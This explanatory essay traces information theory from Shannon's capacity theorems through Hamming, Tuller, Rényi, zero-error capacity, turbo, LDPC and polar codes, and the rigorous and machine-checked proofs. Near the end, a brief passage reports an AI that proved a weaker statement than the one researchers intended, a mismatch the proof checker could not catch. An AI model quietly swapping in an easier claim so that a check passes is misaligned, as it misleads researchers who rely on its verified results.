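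In Theorem 12, Shannon showed that capacity does not depend on the probability of error a user accepts, as long as it is neither 0 nor 1. The theorem concerns the largest number of signals of duration T that a receiver can tell apart with that probability of error. The logarithm of that number, divided by T, approaches C as T grows. With long enough blocks, accepting a failure in one block out of ten instead of one in a million gains almost no speed.

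### A code that one can write down

The paper contains one explicit code that reaches capacity, for an artificial kind of noise. Shannon credited the method to Richard Hamming, a colleague at Bell Laboratories. The noise either leaves a block of seven binary digits unchanged or reverses exactly one of them, and these eight possibilities are equally likely. Identifying which one occurred takes 3 bits, so each block can carry 7 − 3 = 4 bits, and the capacity is 4/7 of a bit per digit.

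In Hamming's code, digits 3, 5, 6 and 7 of each block carry the message. The sender chooses the other three so that each of these sums is even:

- α = X₄ + X₅ + X₆ + X₇
- β = X₂ + X₃ + X₆ + X₇
- γ = X₁ + X₃ + X₅ + X₇

The receiver recalculates the sums and writes 0 for each even sum and 1 for each odd one. These digits, in the order αβγ, form a binary number that gives the position of the wrong digit, or zero if there is none. For the message 1011, the sender transmits 0110011. If noise reverses the sixth digit, the receiver gets 0110001. Then α is 1, β is 3 and γ is 2, which gives 110, binary for 6. The receiver reverses the sixth digit and recovers the message.

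Anyone can use this code with pencil and paper, and it has no codeword list to store. But it fails when noise reverses two or more digits in one block, because the receiver then corrects the block to the wrong one. On the line that reverses one digit in a hundred independently, this happens in about one block out of 500. The code delivers 571 bits per second on this line, with a faulty block every three or four seconds. Shannon's random codes would deliver 900 bits per second with almost no errors, but no engineer in 1948 could have built the equipment for them.

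Telegraph companies already had some unplanned protection against noise. They did not compress English, so most of its redundancy remained in the signal, and a clerk could often work out a garbled letter from the context. Shannon thought that uncompressed English was probably not a bad approximation to an ideal code in many cases, because meaningful English sentences are scattered fairly irregularly among all possible letter sequences.

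### A line with limited power

On telephone and radio circuits the signal can take any value. For these, Shannon worked out the case of white thermal noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies in the band and disturbs each sample of the signal independently, according to the bell curve. If the line has a bandwidth of W, the average signal power is at most P and the noise power is N, the capacity is

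C = W log₂(1 + P/N)

The derivation uses the second form of mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|X), with entropy extended to continuous quantities. The noise adds to the signal and does not depend on it, so H(Y|X) is the entropy of the noise. The sender can therefore maximize the mutual information only by maximizing H(Y). The received power is at most P + N, and white noise has the greatest entropy of any signal with a given power, so the best transmitted signal resembles white noise. The received signal's entropy per sample then exceeds that of the noise by ½ log₂((P + N)/N), and multiplying this by 2W samples per second gives the formula.

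A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz (cycles per second) and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise has a capacity of

3,000 × log₂ 1,001 = about 29,900 bits per second

Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, derived the same limit from geometry. One second of signal on this line consists of 6,000 samples, which he treated as the coordinates of a point in 6,000 dimensions. Noise moves the point in an unpredictable direction, but in so many dimensions the distance is almost always nearly the same. The received point therefore almost always lies within a ball of nearly fixed radius around the original signal, and the receiver can tell signals apart only if their balls do not overlap. All the received signals lie within a larger ball, whose radius is √1,001 times that of the small ones. Volume grows as the 6,000th power of the radius, so at most 1,001^(3,000)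 small balls fit inside. The base-2 logarithm of that number is again about 29,900. To show that a code can approach the limit, Shannon placed the signals at random inside a ball, much as he had chosen codewords at random the year before.

Engineers had lacked a way to calculate how much capacity extra power or bandwidth would add, and the formula gave them one. Doubling the signal power on the telephone line adds only about 3,000 bits per second. Doubling the bandwidth also doubles the noise power that enters the receiver, but the capacity still rises to about 53,800 bits per second. Further widening eventually adds little. At 3 million hertz, the noise is as powerful as the signal and the capacity is 3 million bits per second. No bandwidth would bring it above about 4.3 million. Shannon also compared existing systems with the ideal and found that, over most of the practical range, pulse-code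 modulation needed about 8 decibels more power, or roughly six times as much, so better codes could still improve performance a good deal.

The formula is an idealisation because no signal can be strictly confined to both a band of frequencies and a period of time. *The Capacity of the Band-Limited Gaussian Channel* (1966) explains that Shannon modelled the channel as passing 2W separate numbers per second.

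### Tuller's levels and Wiener's information

Shannon acknowledged that several others had independently found similar formulas, with somewhat different interpretations. One was William Tuller of MIT, who defended a thesis on the subject in 1948 and published it as *Theoretical limitations on the rate of transmission of information* (1949). Tuller corrected Hartley's view of intersymbol interference. Lundheim notes that engineers can in principle remove this interference.

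To include noise, Tuller counted the signal levels that a receiver can distinguish. Let s be the typical size (root mean square) of the largest signal that the system can deliver, and n the typical size of the noise. Tuller assumed that the receiver cannot recognise a change smaller than n but instantly recognises a change equal to n. There are then 1 + s/n distinguishable levels, and with 2B samples per second for T seconds, the information is at most

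H = 2BT log(1 + s/n)

This looks like Shannon's formula, but s/n is a ratio of sizes. Power is proportional to the square of size, so a power ratio of 1,000 corresponds to a ratio of about 31.6. For a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz, the two formulas give these rates in bits per second:

| Power ratio (P/N) | Shannon | Tuller, with s/n = √(P/N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29,900 | 30,200 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 20,800 |
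| 1 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 43 | 825 |

When the signal is strong, Tuller's figure nearly equals the maximum rate that Shannon proved, but it is far above that maximum when the signal is weak.

The weak point of Tuller's count is its assumption about what the receiver can recognise. If the levels are only n apart and the noise follows the bell curve, the noise exceeds half that distance about six times in ten, so a receiver that picks the nearest level would be wrong more often than right. Wider spacing makes errors rarer but lowers the rate, which brings back the trade-off Shannon had shown to be unnecessary. In 1949 Shannon went through a rough count of levels and explained that it treats two signals as distinguishable only if they differ at some moment by more than the expected noise. A receiver can also distinguish signals that differ only slightly at each moment, as long as the difference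 lasts long enough for the evidence to add up. Because Tuller's count leaves out coding over many samples, it cannot give the best rate or prove that nothing better exists.

Counting levels gives the exact capacity for a different kind of noise. Rioul and Magossi (2014), in *On Shannon's Formula and Hartley's Rule*, consider noise that is equally likely to take any value within fixed limits. If the signal can range from −7 to 7 volts and the noise never exceeds 1 volt in either direction, eight levels fit, and the capacity is exactly 3 bits per sample, which the sender can reach without any coding. Shannon's formula gives the same answer, because the ratio of signal power to noise power is 63 and ½ log₂(1 + 63) is 3. Rioul and Magossi show that Shannon's formula also gives the exact capacity for a whole family of channels, which starts with this kind of noise and approaches noise with a bell-curve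 distribution.

Tuller wrote that he had heard of Shannon's work in the spring of 1946, just after completing the basis of his own, and learned the details only in the summer of 1948. Others counted levels in much the same way in 1948, among them Jacques Laplume and André Clavier in France and C. W. Earp. Textbooks later called the result Hartley's law, although Rioul and Magossi point out that Hartley's paper has no formula for noise.

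Norbert Wiener came closer to Shannon in his book *Cybernetics* (1948). He added independent, normally distributed noise to a normally distributed quantity X and asked how much a measurement of the sum reveals about X. His answer was the uncertainty about X before the measurement minus the uncertainty afterwards, which comes to ½ log₂(1 + P/N). This is the mutual information, and it equals Shannon's capacity per sample. But Wiener did not connect his measure to sending a message with few errors. He had no codes, and he did not prove that a line could deliver information at that rate or that it could not deliver more.

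Shannon generously credited Wiener's wartime report with the first clear formulation of communication as a statistical problem. *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949), the book edition of Shannon's paper, includes a note on credit, which says that Shannon developed the use of entropy independently and that Wiener was more concerned with biological applications, such as the nervous system. Wiener later described the theory as the work of "C. E. Shannon and myself". Pierce had heard from people he considered competent that Wiener never found out what Shannon had done because he thought he already knew.

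## Why theorems, not axioms, justify entropy and capacity

Shannon thought his three conditions for a measure of choice lent his definitions only "a certain plausibility", and he justified the definitions by their implications. The most important implications are the coding theorems. An engineer can describe the task of compression without mentioning entropy, and can reject all three conditions, but the limit on compression is still the entropy, H digits per symbol.

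A definition has operational justification when a theorem shows that the defined quantity is the exact limit on how well some task can be done. Axioms show only that a formula behaves as someone thinks a measure should, and reasonable people can start from different axioms.

### Rényi's family of entropies

Shannon's third condition concerns choices made in stages. In 1961 the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, considered a weaker condition, that the entropies of two independent experiments add up. This sounds just as reasonable, but together with the other usual conditions it allows infinitely many formulas, including

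H_α = (1/(1 − α)) × log₂ Σ p^α

Here α, the "order" of the entropy, can be any positive number except 1. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon's entropy, and as α approaches 0, it approaches Hartley's measure, the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes.

For order 2 the formula becomes −log₂ Σp², where Σp² is the probability that two independent draws give the same outcome. Shannon's four-letter source has probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so

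H₂ = −log₂ (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/64) = 1.54 bits

Shannon's entropy for this source is 1.75 bits, and the entropy of order 2 is 1.54. Both measures add across independent letters, giving 3.50 and 3.08 bits for two. They differ when someone chooses a letter in stages, first between A and the rest and then, if necessary, among B, C and D. Shannon's measure still gives 1.75 bits, but the entropy of order 2 rises to 1.71.

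A defender of the axiomatic approach could reply that Rényi's condition is too weak and that a good measure must also be subadditive, meaning that the uncertainty of a pair never exceeds the sum of the separate uncertainties. The entropy of order 2 is not subadditive. Suppose two railway signals are each red one time in five, but never both at once. The entropy of order 2 is 0.56 bits for each signal and 1.18 bits for the pair, more than the sum of the two. Csiszár (2008), in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures*, describes a theorem by Aczél, Forte and Ng that uses this requirement. If a measure is additive, subadditive and continuous, ignores the order of the outcomes, and does not change when someone adds an impossible outcome, it must be Shannon's entropy, up to the choice of unit.

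Csiszár considers this the most intuitively appealing result of its kind. But using these conditions to decide what counts as an information measure would have ruled out the entropy of order 2, which turned out to be the exact answer to a different problem.

### Tasks for the other entropies

Rényi found that problem in the guessing game Twenty Questions. Suppose there are n objects and the player picks questions at random. For each question, every object independently gets the first answer with probability p₁, the second with p₂, and so on. According to Csiszár, in *Stochastics*, Rényi showed that the player needs about log₂ n / H questions to identify one particular object, where H is Shannon's entropy of the answers, and about 2 log₂ n / H₂ questions to tell all the objects apart.

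The entropy of order 2 appears because the second task depends on pairs. Two objects get the same answer to one question with probability Σp², which equals 2^(−H₂). They get the same answers to k questions with probability 2^(−kH₂). There are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that the player still cannot separate is

n²/2 × 2^(−kH₂)

The expected number of pairs of objects with identical answers falls to about one when the number of questions, k, reaches 2 log₂ n / H₂, where n is the number of objects. With a million objects and four possible answers that have the probabilities of Shannon's source, about 11 questions identify one object and about 26 separate them all. Using Shannon's entropy instead of H₂ in the second calculation would give 23 questions, which would leave about 11 pairs with identical answers.

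Campbell found a use for entropies of other orders in data compression. Suppose the penalty for a codeword doubles with each extra digit. For the four-letter source, the best codes for long blocks then have the same average penalty as a code that always uses 1.87 digits per letter, and 1.87 is the source's entropy of order 1/2. Shannon's code for this source, which is optimal when every digit adds the same penalty, does only as well as a code that always uses 2 digits per letter. In cryptography, the entropy of order 2 helps determine how many secret digits two people can safely extract from a key that an eavesdropper partly knows.

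Tasks also help us choose between formulas that look equally natural. Shannon's mutual information can be written in several equivalent ways, but the generalizations of these expressions to other orders give different values. Csiszár prefers the version with a demonstrated use in coding.

Conditions were still useful, since they led Rényi to his family of information measures before he knew of any use for most of them. Csiszár knew of one other case where conditions had produced a new measure of practical interest. He also credits the axiomatic approach with proving that no measure has certain combinations of properties. Rényi thought that the two approaches should check each other, and that a quantity deserves to be called an information measure only if it helps to solve concrete problems.

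### No errors at all

An operational justification applies only to the task in its theorem. Shannon's capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry messages with an arbitrarily small probability of error. In 1956 he asked what the highest rate is if errors must be impossible, and the answer was a different quantity, the zero-error capacity.

A typewriter with five keys, numbered 0 to 4 and arranged in a ring, shows the difference. Each key prints either its own number or the next one, so key 4 prints 4 or 0. If the two results are equally likely, the ordinary capacity is log₂ 5 − 1 = 1.32 bits per keystroke. If each key prints the next number only one time in a thousand, the capacity is 2.31 bits.

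For zero error, only the possibility of confusion matters. A typist who uses only keys 0 and 2 can never be misunderstood, and any third key could be confused with one of them. That gives 1 bit per keystroke. Using these two keys twice gives four messages, but Shannon found five safe pairs:

00, 12, 24, 31, 43

In any two of these pairs, the keys in at least one position are not neighbours on the ring, so the reader can always tell the pairs apart. Sending one of five messages with two keystrokes gives ½ log₂ 5, or about 1.16 bits per keystroke. Shannon could not rule out that longer codes would do better. He knew only that the zero-error capacity lay between 1.16 and 1.32 bits per keystroke, because it cannot exceed the ordinary capacity, whatever the probabilities of misprints.

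László Lovász proved in 1979 that 1.16 is the limit. He represented the five keys by the ribs of an umbrella, each one unit long, and opened it until the ribs of any two non-neighbouring keys were at right angles. The handle, also one unit long, then has a component along each rib whose square is 1/√5. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the handle's components along perpendicular directions add up to at most one. If no two of M keys can be confused, their ribs are perpendicular, so M/√5 ≤ 1 and M is at most √5.

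For messages of d keystrokes, Lovász combined the ribs into vectors in a space with more dimensions. The vectors are again perpendicular for any two messages that the reader can always tell apart, and each vector's squared component becomes (1/√5)^d. So there can be at most (√5)^d safe messages, which limits the rate to log₂ √5, or about 1.16 bits per keystroke.

The line that reverses one digit in a hundred has a zero-error capacity of zero, because the noise could in principle turn any message into any other.

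### Longer rings and AI

If the ring has an even number of keys, using every second key is optimal. For odd rings with more than five keys, nobody had found the exact answer by August 2026, although AI had helped improve the known codes. For seven keys, Lovász's method gives an upper limit equivalent to 3.3177 perfectly distinguishable keys. *Shannon capacity of the 7-cycle*, a web page about the problem, notes that his limit may be exact for every odd ring, but this is unproved.

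The best code before 2026 was a set of 367 safe messages of five keystrokes, which Polak and Schrijver published in 2019. The fifth root of 367 is 3.2579, so the code was equivalent to having that many distinguishable keys. Joining these messages in pairs gives 367² = 134,689 messages of ten keystrokes. In *Improved lower bounds for the Shannon capacity of odd cycles* (2026), Itty, Rosin and colleagues found a set of 134,753. They removed eight of the original messages, which left 359² pairs, and added two specially constructed groups of 8 × 367 messages each.

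Tandon (2026), in *Strengthening Recursive Constructions for Zero-Error Shannon Capacity*, reports finding this set through repeated exchanges with a language model, and says the conventional search methods they tried did not find it. Yu Gao then turned the idea into a repeatable procedure for building ever longer codes. Buys, Polak and Zuiddam (2026), in *Lean-verified lower bounds for the Shannon capacity of odd cycles*, used ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Claude Opus 5 to find better codes for seven odd rings with 7 to 23 keys, and verified the results in the proof-checking language Lean. Tandon's code for seven keys uses messages of 500 keystrokes and raises the figure to 3.25883. All the 2026 gains together close less than 2 per cent of the gap between the 2019 code and Lovász's limit.

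Zero-error capacity has a clear operational meaning because it is defined as the best rate that any code achieves without errors. But there is no general formula for calculating it. Mathematicians could define a limit this way for almost any task and still not know its value. Shannon's 1948 theorem was more useful because it connected such a limit to a formula that an engineer could evaluate.

### Channels that do not average out

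Shannon's formula for capacity also fails for some channels that are not ergodic. Suppose a coin toss at the start of each telephone call determines whether the whole call uses a perfect line or one that delivers only noise. The formula gives the largest average mutual information, which is about half a bit per digit. But about half of all calls fail at any positive rate, so the capacity for arbitrarily rare errors is zero. If the customer accepts failure in 60 per cent of calls, the capacity is a full bit per digit.

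In 1994 Sergio Verdú and Te Sun Han published a formula that covers such channels. For a transmitted block x of n digits and a received block y, it uses the quantity

(1/n) × log₂ [P(y given x) / P(y)]

This measures how much information a particular received block gives about the block the operator sent. Its average over all blocks is the mutual information per digit. On an ordinary noisy line, nearly all long blocks give a value close to the average. In the telephone exchange, the value is close to 1 for half the calls and close to 0 for the other half.

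Verdú and Han proved that capacity is the highest level that this value almost never falls below in long blocks, given the best choice of input statistics. For the exchange, that level is zero. If the coin chose between two lines with capacities of 919 and 600 bits per second, each as likely to corrupt a zero as a one, the average would be about 760, but the capacity would be 600. For ordinary noisy lines, their formula gives the same answer as Shannon's.

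### Codes that come close to capacity

Shannon proved in 1948 that good codes exist, but his random codes were too large to use. Engineers measure how far a practical code is from the limit by the extra signal power it needs, in decibels. One decibel is about 26 per cent more power. If a code sends two binary digits for each message bit, each as one of two voltages, the energy per message bit divided by the noise power per hertz must be at least 0.19 decibels in white noise. A standard code of the 1970s, which the Voyager space probes used, needed about 4.5 decibels, roughly 2.7 times the minimum power, to keep errors down to one bit in 100,000.

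In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which achieved the same error rate at 0.7 decibels, about half a decibel above the limit. The transmitter calculates one set of check digits from the message and another from the message in shuffled order. The receiver has a decoder for each set. One decoder estimates how likely each message digit is to be a 1 and passes its estimates to the other, which improves them and passes them back. The 1993 system worked on blocks of 65,536 digits and repeated this exchange 18 times.

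Robert Gallager had described codes with a similar decoding method in his 1960 doctoral thesis at MIT. Like Hamming's code, his low-density parity-check codes require certain sums of digits to be even, but they can use thousands of sums, each involving only a few digits. The decoder can therefore revise its estimates one small sum at a time. The calculations were too demanding for the computers of the day, and most engineers forgot the codes until David MacKay, Radford Neal and others revived them in the mid-1990s. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues used a code of this type, with blocks ten million digits long, to come within 0.04 decibels of the limit at an error rate of one bit in a million.

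These results came from simulations. In 2009 Erdal Arıkan published polar codes, along with a proof that they reach capacity on every channel that has two input symbols, treats them alike and disturbs each digit independently. A line that erases half of all digits at random shows how they work:

1. The sender wants to transmit two digits, u₁ and u₂. The line carries u₂ and the sum u₁ + u₂, which counts as 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd.
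2. The receiver works out u₁ first. This requires both transmitted digits, so it fails with probability 3/4.
3. If the receiver knows u₁, either transmitted digit is enough to find u₂. This fails with probability 1/4.
4. The sender applies the same step to the results. The failure probabilities become 15/16, 9/16, 7/16 and 1/16. Their average is still 1/2, but they spread further apart with each repetition.

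After many repetitions, nearly every position is either almost perfect or almost useless. The fraction of almost perfect positions approaches 1/2, which is the capacity of the line. The sender puts the message in those positions and fills the others with digits that the receiver already knows. The work of encoding and decoding a block of N digits grows only in proportion to N log N.

4G mobile networks use turbo codes for data. 5G networks use low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes for data and polar codes for most control messages. Newer versions of Wi-Fi and satellite television also use LDPC codes. A 5G network encodes data in blocks of at most 8,448 bits. Longer blocks would let it work closer to capacity, but would increase the delay and the memory each phone needs.

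## Making the proofs rigorous, 1949 to now

Shannon's 1948 paper gave mostly sketches of proofs for the limit against which engineers measure turbo codes and their successors. Joseph Doob, a leading American probability theorist, reviewed the paper for *Mathematical Reviews* in 1949. He found the discussion suggestive rather than mathematical and added that "it is not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". According to *Mathematical Intentions, Honorable and Otherwise*, a chapter from a biography of Shannon, the sentence irritated Shannon's supporters for years. Some engineers complained instead that the paper, with its 23 theorems, was too mathematical.

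Shannon had admitted in the paper that he took occasional liberties with limits, which he thought he could justify in every case of practical interest. In *Profile of Claude Shannon*, nearly forty years later, he said that Doob had not read the paper carefully, and that he himself had been confident of his results "not only in an intuitive way but in a rigorous way". The results held up, but his claim to rigour is harder to accept, because one of his theorems had no published proof until 1957.

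### What was missing

The 1948 paper had three main gaps:

- Shannon proved his theorem about typical sequences only for Markov sources, in which a limited record of the past, such as the last letter, fixes the probabilities of the next symbol. His three-letter language is one.
- His proof that good codes exist for noisy lines was incomplete even for Markov sources. The received signal shows one difficulty. If an operator sends the three-letter language over a noisy line, the received text is generally not Markov, because noise may have altered the last letter and the earlier ones then help to predict the next. Shannon's argument counts typical received signals, but his theorem did not cover them.
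- He had no full proof of the converse, that every code fails above capacity. He argued that some equivocation must remain, without showing how often messages must go wrong. His Theorem 12, which implies that accepting more errors gains almost no speed, needs a much stronger result.

### McMillan's theorem for ergodic sources

Brockway McMillan, Shannon's colleague at Bell Laboratories, began repairing Shannon's proofs in *The Basic Theorems of Information Theory* (1953), which gave exact definitions of a source, a channel and a code. The paper defines a source as an alphabet together with probabilities for sets of sequences that run endlessly in both directions. A source is stationary if shifting the sequences by one place leaves the probabilities unchanged. A stationary source is ergodic if every set of sequences that the shift leaves unchanged has probability 0 or 1. The office that tosses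 a coin to choose between English and German is not ergodic, because the shift leaves the set of all-English sequences unchanged and that set has probability 1/2.

McMillan proved that for any stationary ergodic source with a finite alphabet, the quantity

−(1/n) log p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

is almost certain to be close to the entropy H when n is large. Such a source therefore has about 2^(Hn) typical sequences of length n, however far back its memory reaches.

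Unlimited memory makes the proof difficult. The logarithm of a message's probability is a sum with one term for each letter, and each term depends on how likely that letter was, given all the letters before it. If only the last two letters mattered, the ergodic theorem, which equates averages along one sequence with averages over all sequences, would be enough. With unlimited memory, each term depends on a longer past than the one before, so the proof has to show that lengthening the past eventually makes almost no difference. The Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin later showed this using martingale convergence theorems, a part of probability theory that Doob had done much to create.

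### Fano's inequality and the weak converse

Shannon's argument for the converse assumed that rare errors leave little equivocation. Fano's inequality makes this exact. Suppose the sender chooses one of N messages, and the receiver's best guess is wrong with probability P. Then

H(X|Y) ≤ −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P) + P log(N − 1)

The right side is the information needed to correct the receiver in two stages. An observer first reports whether the guess was right, which takes at most one bit. If the guess was wrong, which happens with probability P, the observer then identifies the true message among the other N − 1, using at most log(N − 1) bits on average.

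On the line that reverses one digit in a hundred, an engineer can apply this to the attempt to send 950 bits per second, or 0.95 bits per digit:

1. With n digits the engineer sends one of 2^(0.95n) equally likely messages, so the receiver starts with 0.95n bits of uncertainty.
2. The line can remove at most 0.919n bits. This needs a proof, because a clever code might convey more per digit in blocks than digit by digit. On a line without memory, noise disturbs each digit separately, and the received block has the most entropy when its digits are independent. The information in a block is therefore at most the sum of what single digits can convey.
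3. At least 0.031n bits of uncertainty remain. By Fano's inequality, the remainder is at most 1 + 0.95nP. For long blocks, P must therefore be at least about 3 per cent.

This is a weak converse. It shows that errors cannot become arbitrarily rare above capacity, but a customer who accepts one bad block in twenty might still hope to use the line at 950 bits per second.

### Feinstein builds a code one word at a time

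Amiel Feinstein replaced random codes with a different construction. Feinstein (1954), in *A New Basic Theorem of Information Theory*, his doctoral thesis at MIT, adds codewords one at a time until no more fit. With blocks of 100,000 digits on the same line, the method works as follows:

1. The engineer decides to accept one failure in a million blocks. Any sequence can be the first codeword. The engineer reserves for it all the received blocks that differ from it in at most 1,200 places, of which there are at most about 2^(9,380).
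2. The next codeword can be any sequence that noise will turn into a nearby, unreserved block with a probability of at least 999,999 in a million. The engineer reserves those blocks for it.
3. The engineer repeats this until no remaining sequence qualifies.

The code is large because the process has stopped. Every sequence outside the code must have a chance of at least about one in a million of landing on a reserved block, or the engineer could have added it. The codewords themselves land on reserved blocks almost always. If an operator sent a sequence chosen by coin tosses, every received block would be equally likely, so the reserved blocks must make up at least about a millionth of all 2^(100,000). Each codeword reserved no more than 2^(9,380) of them, so the number of codewords is at least about

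2^(100,000) / (10⁶ × 2^(9,380)) = 2^(90,600)

This is more than enough to send 900 bits per second. For other channels, Feinstein's general proof uses the typical received sequences for each input instead of the blocks within 1,200 places.

Every codeword in this code meets the same standard. Shannon had bounded only the average failure rate, so a few of his codewords might have failed nearly every time. Deleting the worse half of the codewords is a simple way to fix Shannon's version. The rest fail at most twice as often as the original average, and each block carries only one bit less. Feinstein's codes were no easier to use than random ones, since finding the next codeword would require an impossibly long search.

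Feinstein also noticed that capacity can be defined from his theorem without using information, as the largest number C such that codes of this kind exist at every rate below C. The theorem then shows that C equals the largest mutual information. He argued that any definition of an intuitive concept needs this sort of operational justification.

Feinstein gave complete proofs only for memoryless channels with independent inputs. He sketched an extension to channels with finite memory but left open whether the converse holds for them.

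### Khinchin separates two theorems

In *On the Fundamental Theorems of Information Theory* (1956), Khinchin set out to prove the results for any ergodic source and any stationary channel with finite memory. In such a channel, the received signal may depend on a fixed number of earlier symbols as well as the current one, as when pulses run together in an undersea cable. Khinchin had published a paper on entropy in 1953, and he built the 1956 paper on McMillan's and Feinstein's methods.

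Shannon had stated his noisy-channel theorem in terms of both equivocation and the probability of error, as if the two were interchangeable. Khinchin treated them as separate theorems, because a low equivocation doesn't guarantee a low probability of error. Suppose a code delivers blocks of 100,000 binary digits perfectly except for one digit in each, which the receiver has to guess. The equivocation is only 0.00001 bits per digit, but half the blocks contain an error.

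Fano's inequality shows that rare errors imply little equivocation per digit. But the equivocation of a whole block can stay well above zero if the failure rate falls only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the block length, because the number of messages grows exponentially with n. Feinstein had proved that his codes' failure rate falls faster than 1/n for channels without memory, so the equivocation of the whole block also goes to zero. For sources and channels with memory, deriving the equivocation theorem from the error theorem involved what Khinchin called considerable additional difficulties.

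### Wolfowitz proves the strong converse

The statistician Jacob Wolfowitz closed the gap in Theorem 12 for channels with two symbols and no memory. Wolfowitz, in *The Coding of Messages Subject to Chance Errors* (1957), noted that Khinchin had found neither a proof nor an outline of one in Shannon's paper or the later literature. Wolfowitz showed that if a customer accepts any fixed failure rate below 100 per cent, a code with n digits per block has at most

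2^(nC + K√n)

codewords. The constant K depends on the channel and the accepted failure rate, but not on n. Above capacity, the failure rate of every series of codes therefore tends to one as the blocks get longer.

Simple counting gives the same conclusion for the line that reverses one digit in a hundred. Suppose the customer accepts 99 failures in every 100 blocks of 100,000 digits. Each codeword still needs its own set of received blocks, large enough that the noise turns the codeword into one of them 1 per cent of the time. Even if the engineer picks the likeliest blocks, each set needs about 2^(7,600) of them. Only 2^(100,000) blocks exist and codewords cannot share them, so the code has at most about 2^(92,400) codewords. Accepting this failure rate raises the limit from 919 bits per second to only about 924, and longer blocks would shrink that gain.

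When noise affects zeros and ones differently, codewords with many ones may need more or fewer reserved blocks than others. Wolfowitz therefore sorted the codewords into roughly √n groups by their proportion of ones and bounded the size of each group separately. Combining the groups multiplies the bound by about √n, which hardly changes its exponent.

Wolfowitz also doubted whether random codes are codes at all. He defined a code as a definite list of codewords, each with its own set of received sequences, and required every codeword to get through with at least the promised probability. He assumed nothing about how often the sender uses each codeword. His objection to calling a random procedure a code is fair, but it does not undermine Shannon's conclusion, because deleting the less reliable half of the codewords in a good random code leaves a list that meets Wolfowitz's definition.

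### Who gave the first complete proof?

The participants disagreed about how much had been proved. Wolfowitz wrote that Shannon had proved the existence of random codes with the required property, and credited Feinstein and Khinchin with extending this to codes in Wolfowitz's own stricter sense. He described Feinstein's work as not entirely rigorous. Khinchin found gaps in Shannon's proof even for Markov sources, thought McMillan had only begun to fill them, and accepted Feinstein's proof in full only for the simplest case. Sherman (1959), in *Book Reviews*, credited Khinchin with the first complete critical survey of the subject but noted that he had made a mistake in defining channels with memory, which made his work wrong at one point.

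Sources also differ on who first proved the converse. Feinstein called it well known and cited Fano's 1952 lecture notes, while Sherman wrote that Wolfowitz was the first to prove it. Both can be right, since Feinstein needed only the weak converse and Wolfowitz proved the strong one. *Kolmogorov's Legacy* (Levashkin, Alexandrov and Guzmán-Arenas, 2020) credits Andrei Kolmogorov and his followers with making Shannon's results rigorous, which gives too little weight to McMillan, Feinstein and Wolfowitz, all of whom worked in the United States.

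### Why the results survived

None of these repairs required withdrawing a central result. The information theorist Sergio Verdú judged that essentially everything Shannon claimed was true, though the paper was weak on converses. Kolmogorov wrote that Shannon had left his successors to rigorously justify difficult cases, but that his mathematical intuition was amazingly accurate.

The structure of the problem helped Shannon's intuitive arguments succeed. Below capacity, his estimate of the number of plausible wrong codewords shrinks exponentially as blocks get longer. The estimate can therefore be wrong by an enormous factor without changing the conclusion, as long as the exponent is roughly right, and Shannon's exponents were correct. He had also restricted his sources to ergodic ones, which excluded cases where averages along a single message don't represent the source as a whole.

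The rigorous proofs also extended and sharpened Shannon's results. McMillan's theorem extended the limit on compression to sources with unlimited memory. Shannon had described an error term only as small compared with n, and Wolfowitz replaced it with a term of order √n, which matters to anyone choosing a block length. If the customer on the example line accepts one failed block in a million, with blocks of 100,000 digits, the counting argument limits any code to about 909 bits per second, and Feinstein's construction reaches 906.

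The work also linked information theory with ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in systems that change over time. In 1958 Kolmogorov adapted entropy to such systems. He used it to show that an endless series of fair coin tosses cannot be recoded, reversibly and by a rule that stays the same at every moment, into an endless series of choices among three equally likely symbols. Such a recoding would have to preserve entropy, but the coin has 1 bit per toss and the three-way choice has about 1.58 bits.

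American mathematicians were slow to take an interest. Kolmogorov recalled that at a 1954 congress in Amsterdam, American specialists in probability thought he was making too much of Shannon's work. According to Sherman, the 1957 English translation of Khinchin's papers made the subject respectable among mathematicians in the United States. In 1963 Shannon gave the American Mathematical Society's Gibbs Lecture, and Doob, then the society's president, introduced him.

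### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. In *Formalization of Shannon's Theorems in SSReflect-Coq*, Affeldt and Hagiwara (2012) used the proof assistant Coq to check both halves of the source coding theorem and the existence of good codes for noisy channels without memory. *Formalization of Shannon's Theorems Using the Coq Proof-Assistant* later reported that the work on both coding theorems was complete.

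Textbook proofs often establish a result "for n sufficiently large" without specifying how large. Affeldt and Hagiwara worked out explicit values. For typical sequences, they required n to be at least σ²/ε³, where σ² is the variance of −log p for a single symbol and ε is both the permitted deviation from the entropy and the permitted probability of a larger deviation. For the railway signal box, σ² is about 0.90, so with ε = 0.01 the formula gives about 900,000 reports. A bell-curve estimate suggests that about 60,000 would be enough, so the checked bound is safe but far from tight.

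Mathematicians have since checked more of the theory in Lean. *Shannon Entropy Characterization in Lean* contains a proof that only Shannon's formula for entropy meets his conditions. *Lean-QIT* (2026) covers quantum coding theorems, including one for source coding. New results can now appear with formal proofs, as in *A New Upper Bound on the Binary Deletion Channel Capacity* (Soysal, 2026), which includes a Lean proof of an upper limit on the capacity of channels that drop digits without leaving a gap to show where.

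*Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents the first Lean proof of the rate-distortion theorem, which gives the limit on compression when an approximate copy is good enough. If one wrong report in a hundred is acceptable, the limit for the railway's signal box falls from 0.469 to 0.388 binary digits per report. The team wrote and checked the definitions and the statement of the main theorem, then used AI to help complete the proof.

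For a rate exactly equal to the limit, the AI used a weaker definition of "achievable" than the team had used for rates above it. Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the statement it is given, so it could not detect that this statement was not the one the team intended. Yan and colleagues found the mismatch by reading the statement, then proved the intended version.

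## Meaning left out: Weaver, Carnap, Bar-Hillel and Shannon's warning, 1948–1956

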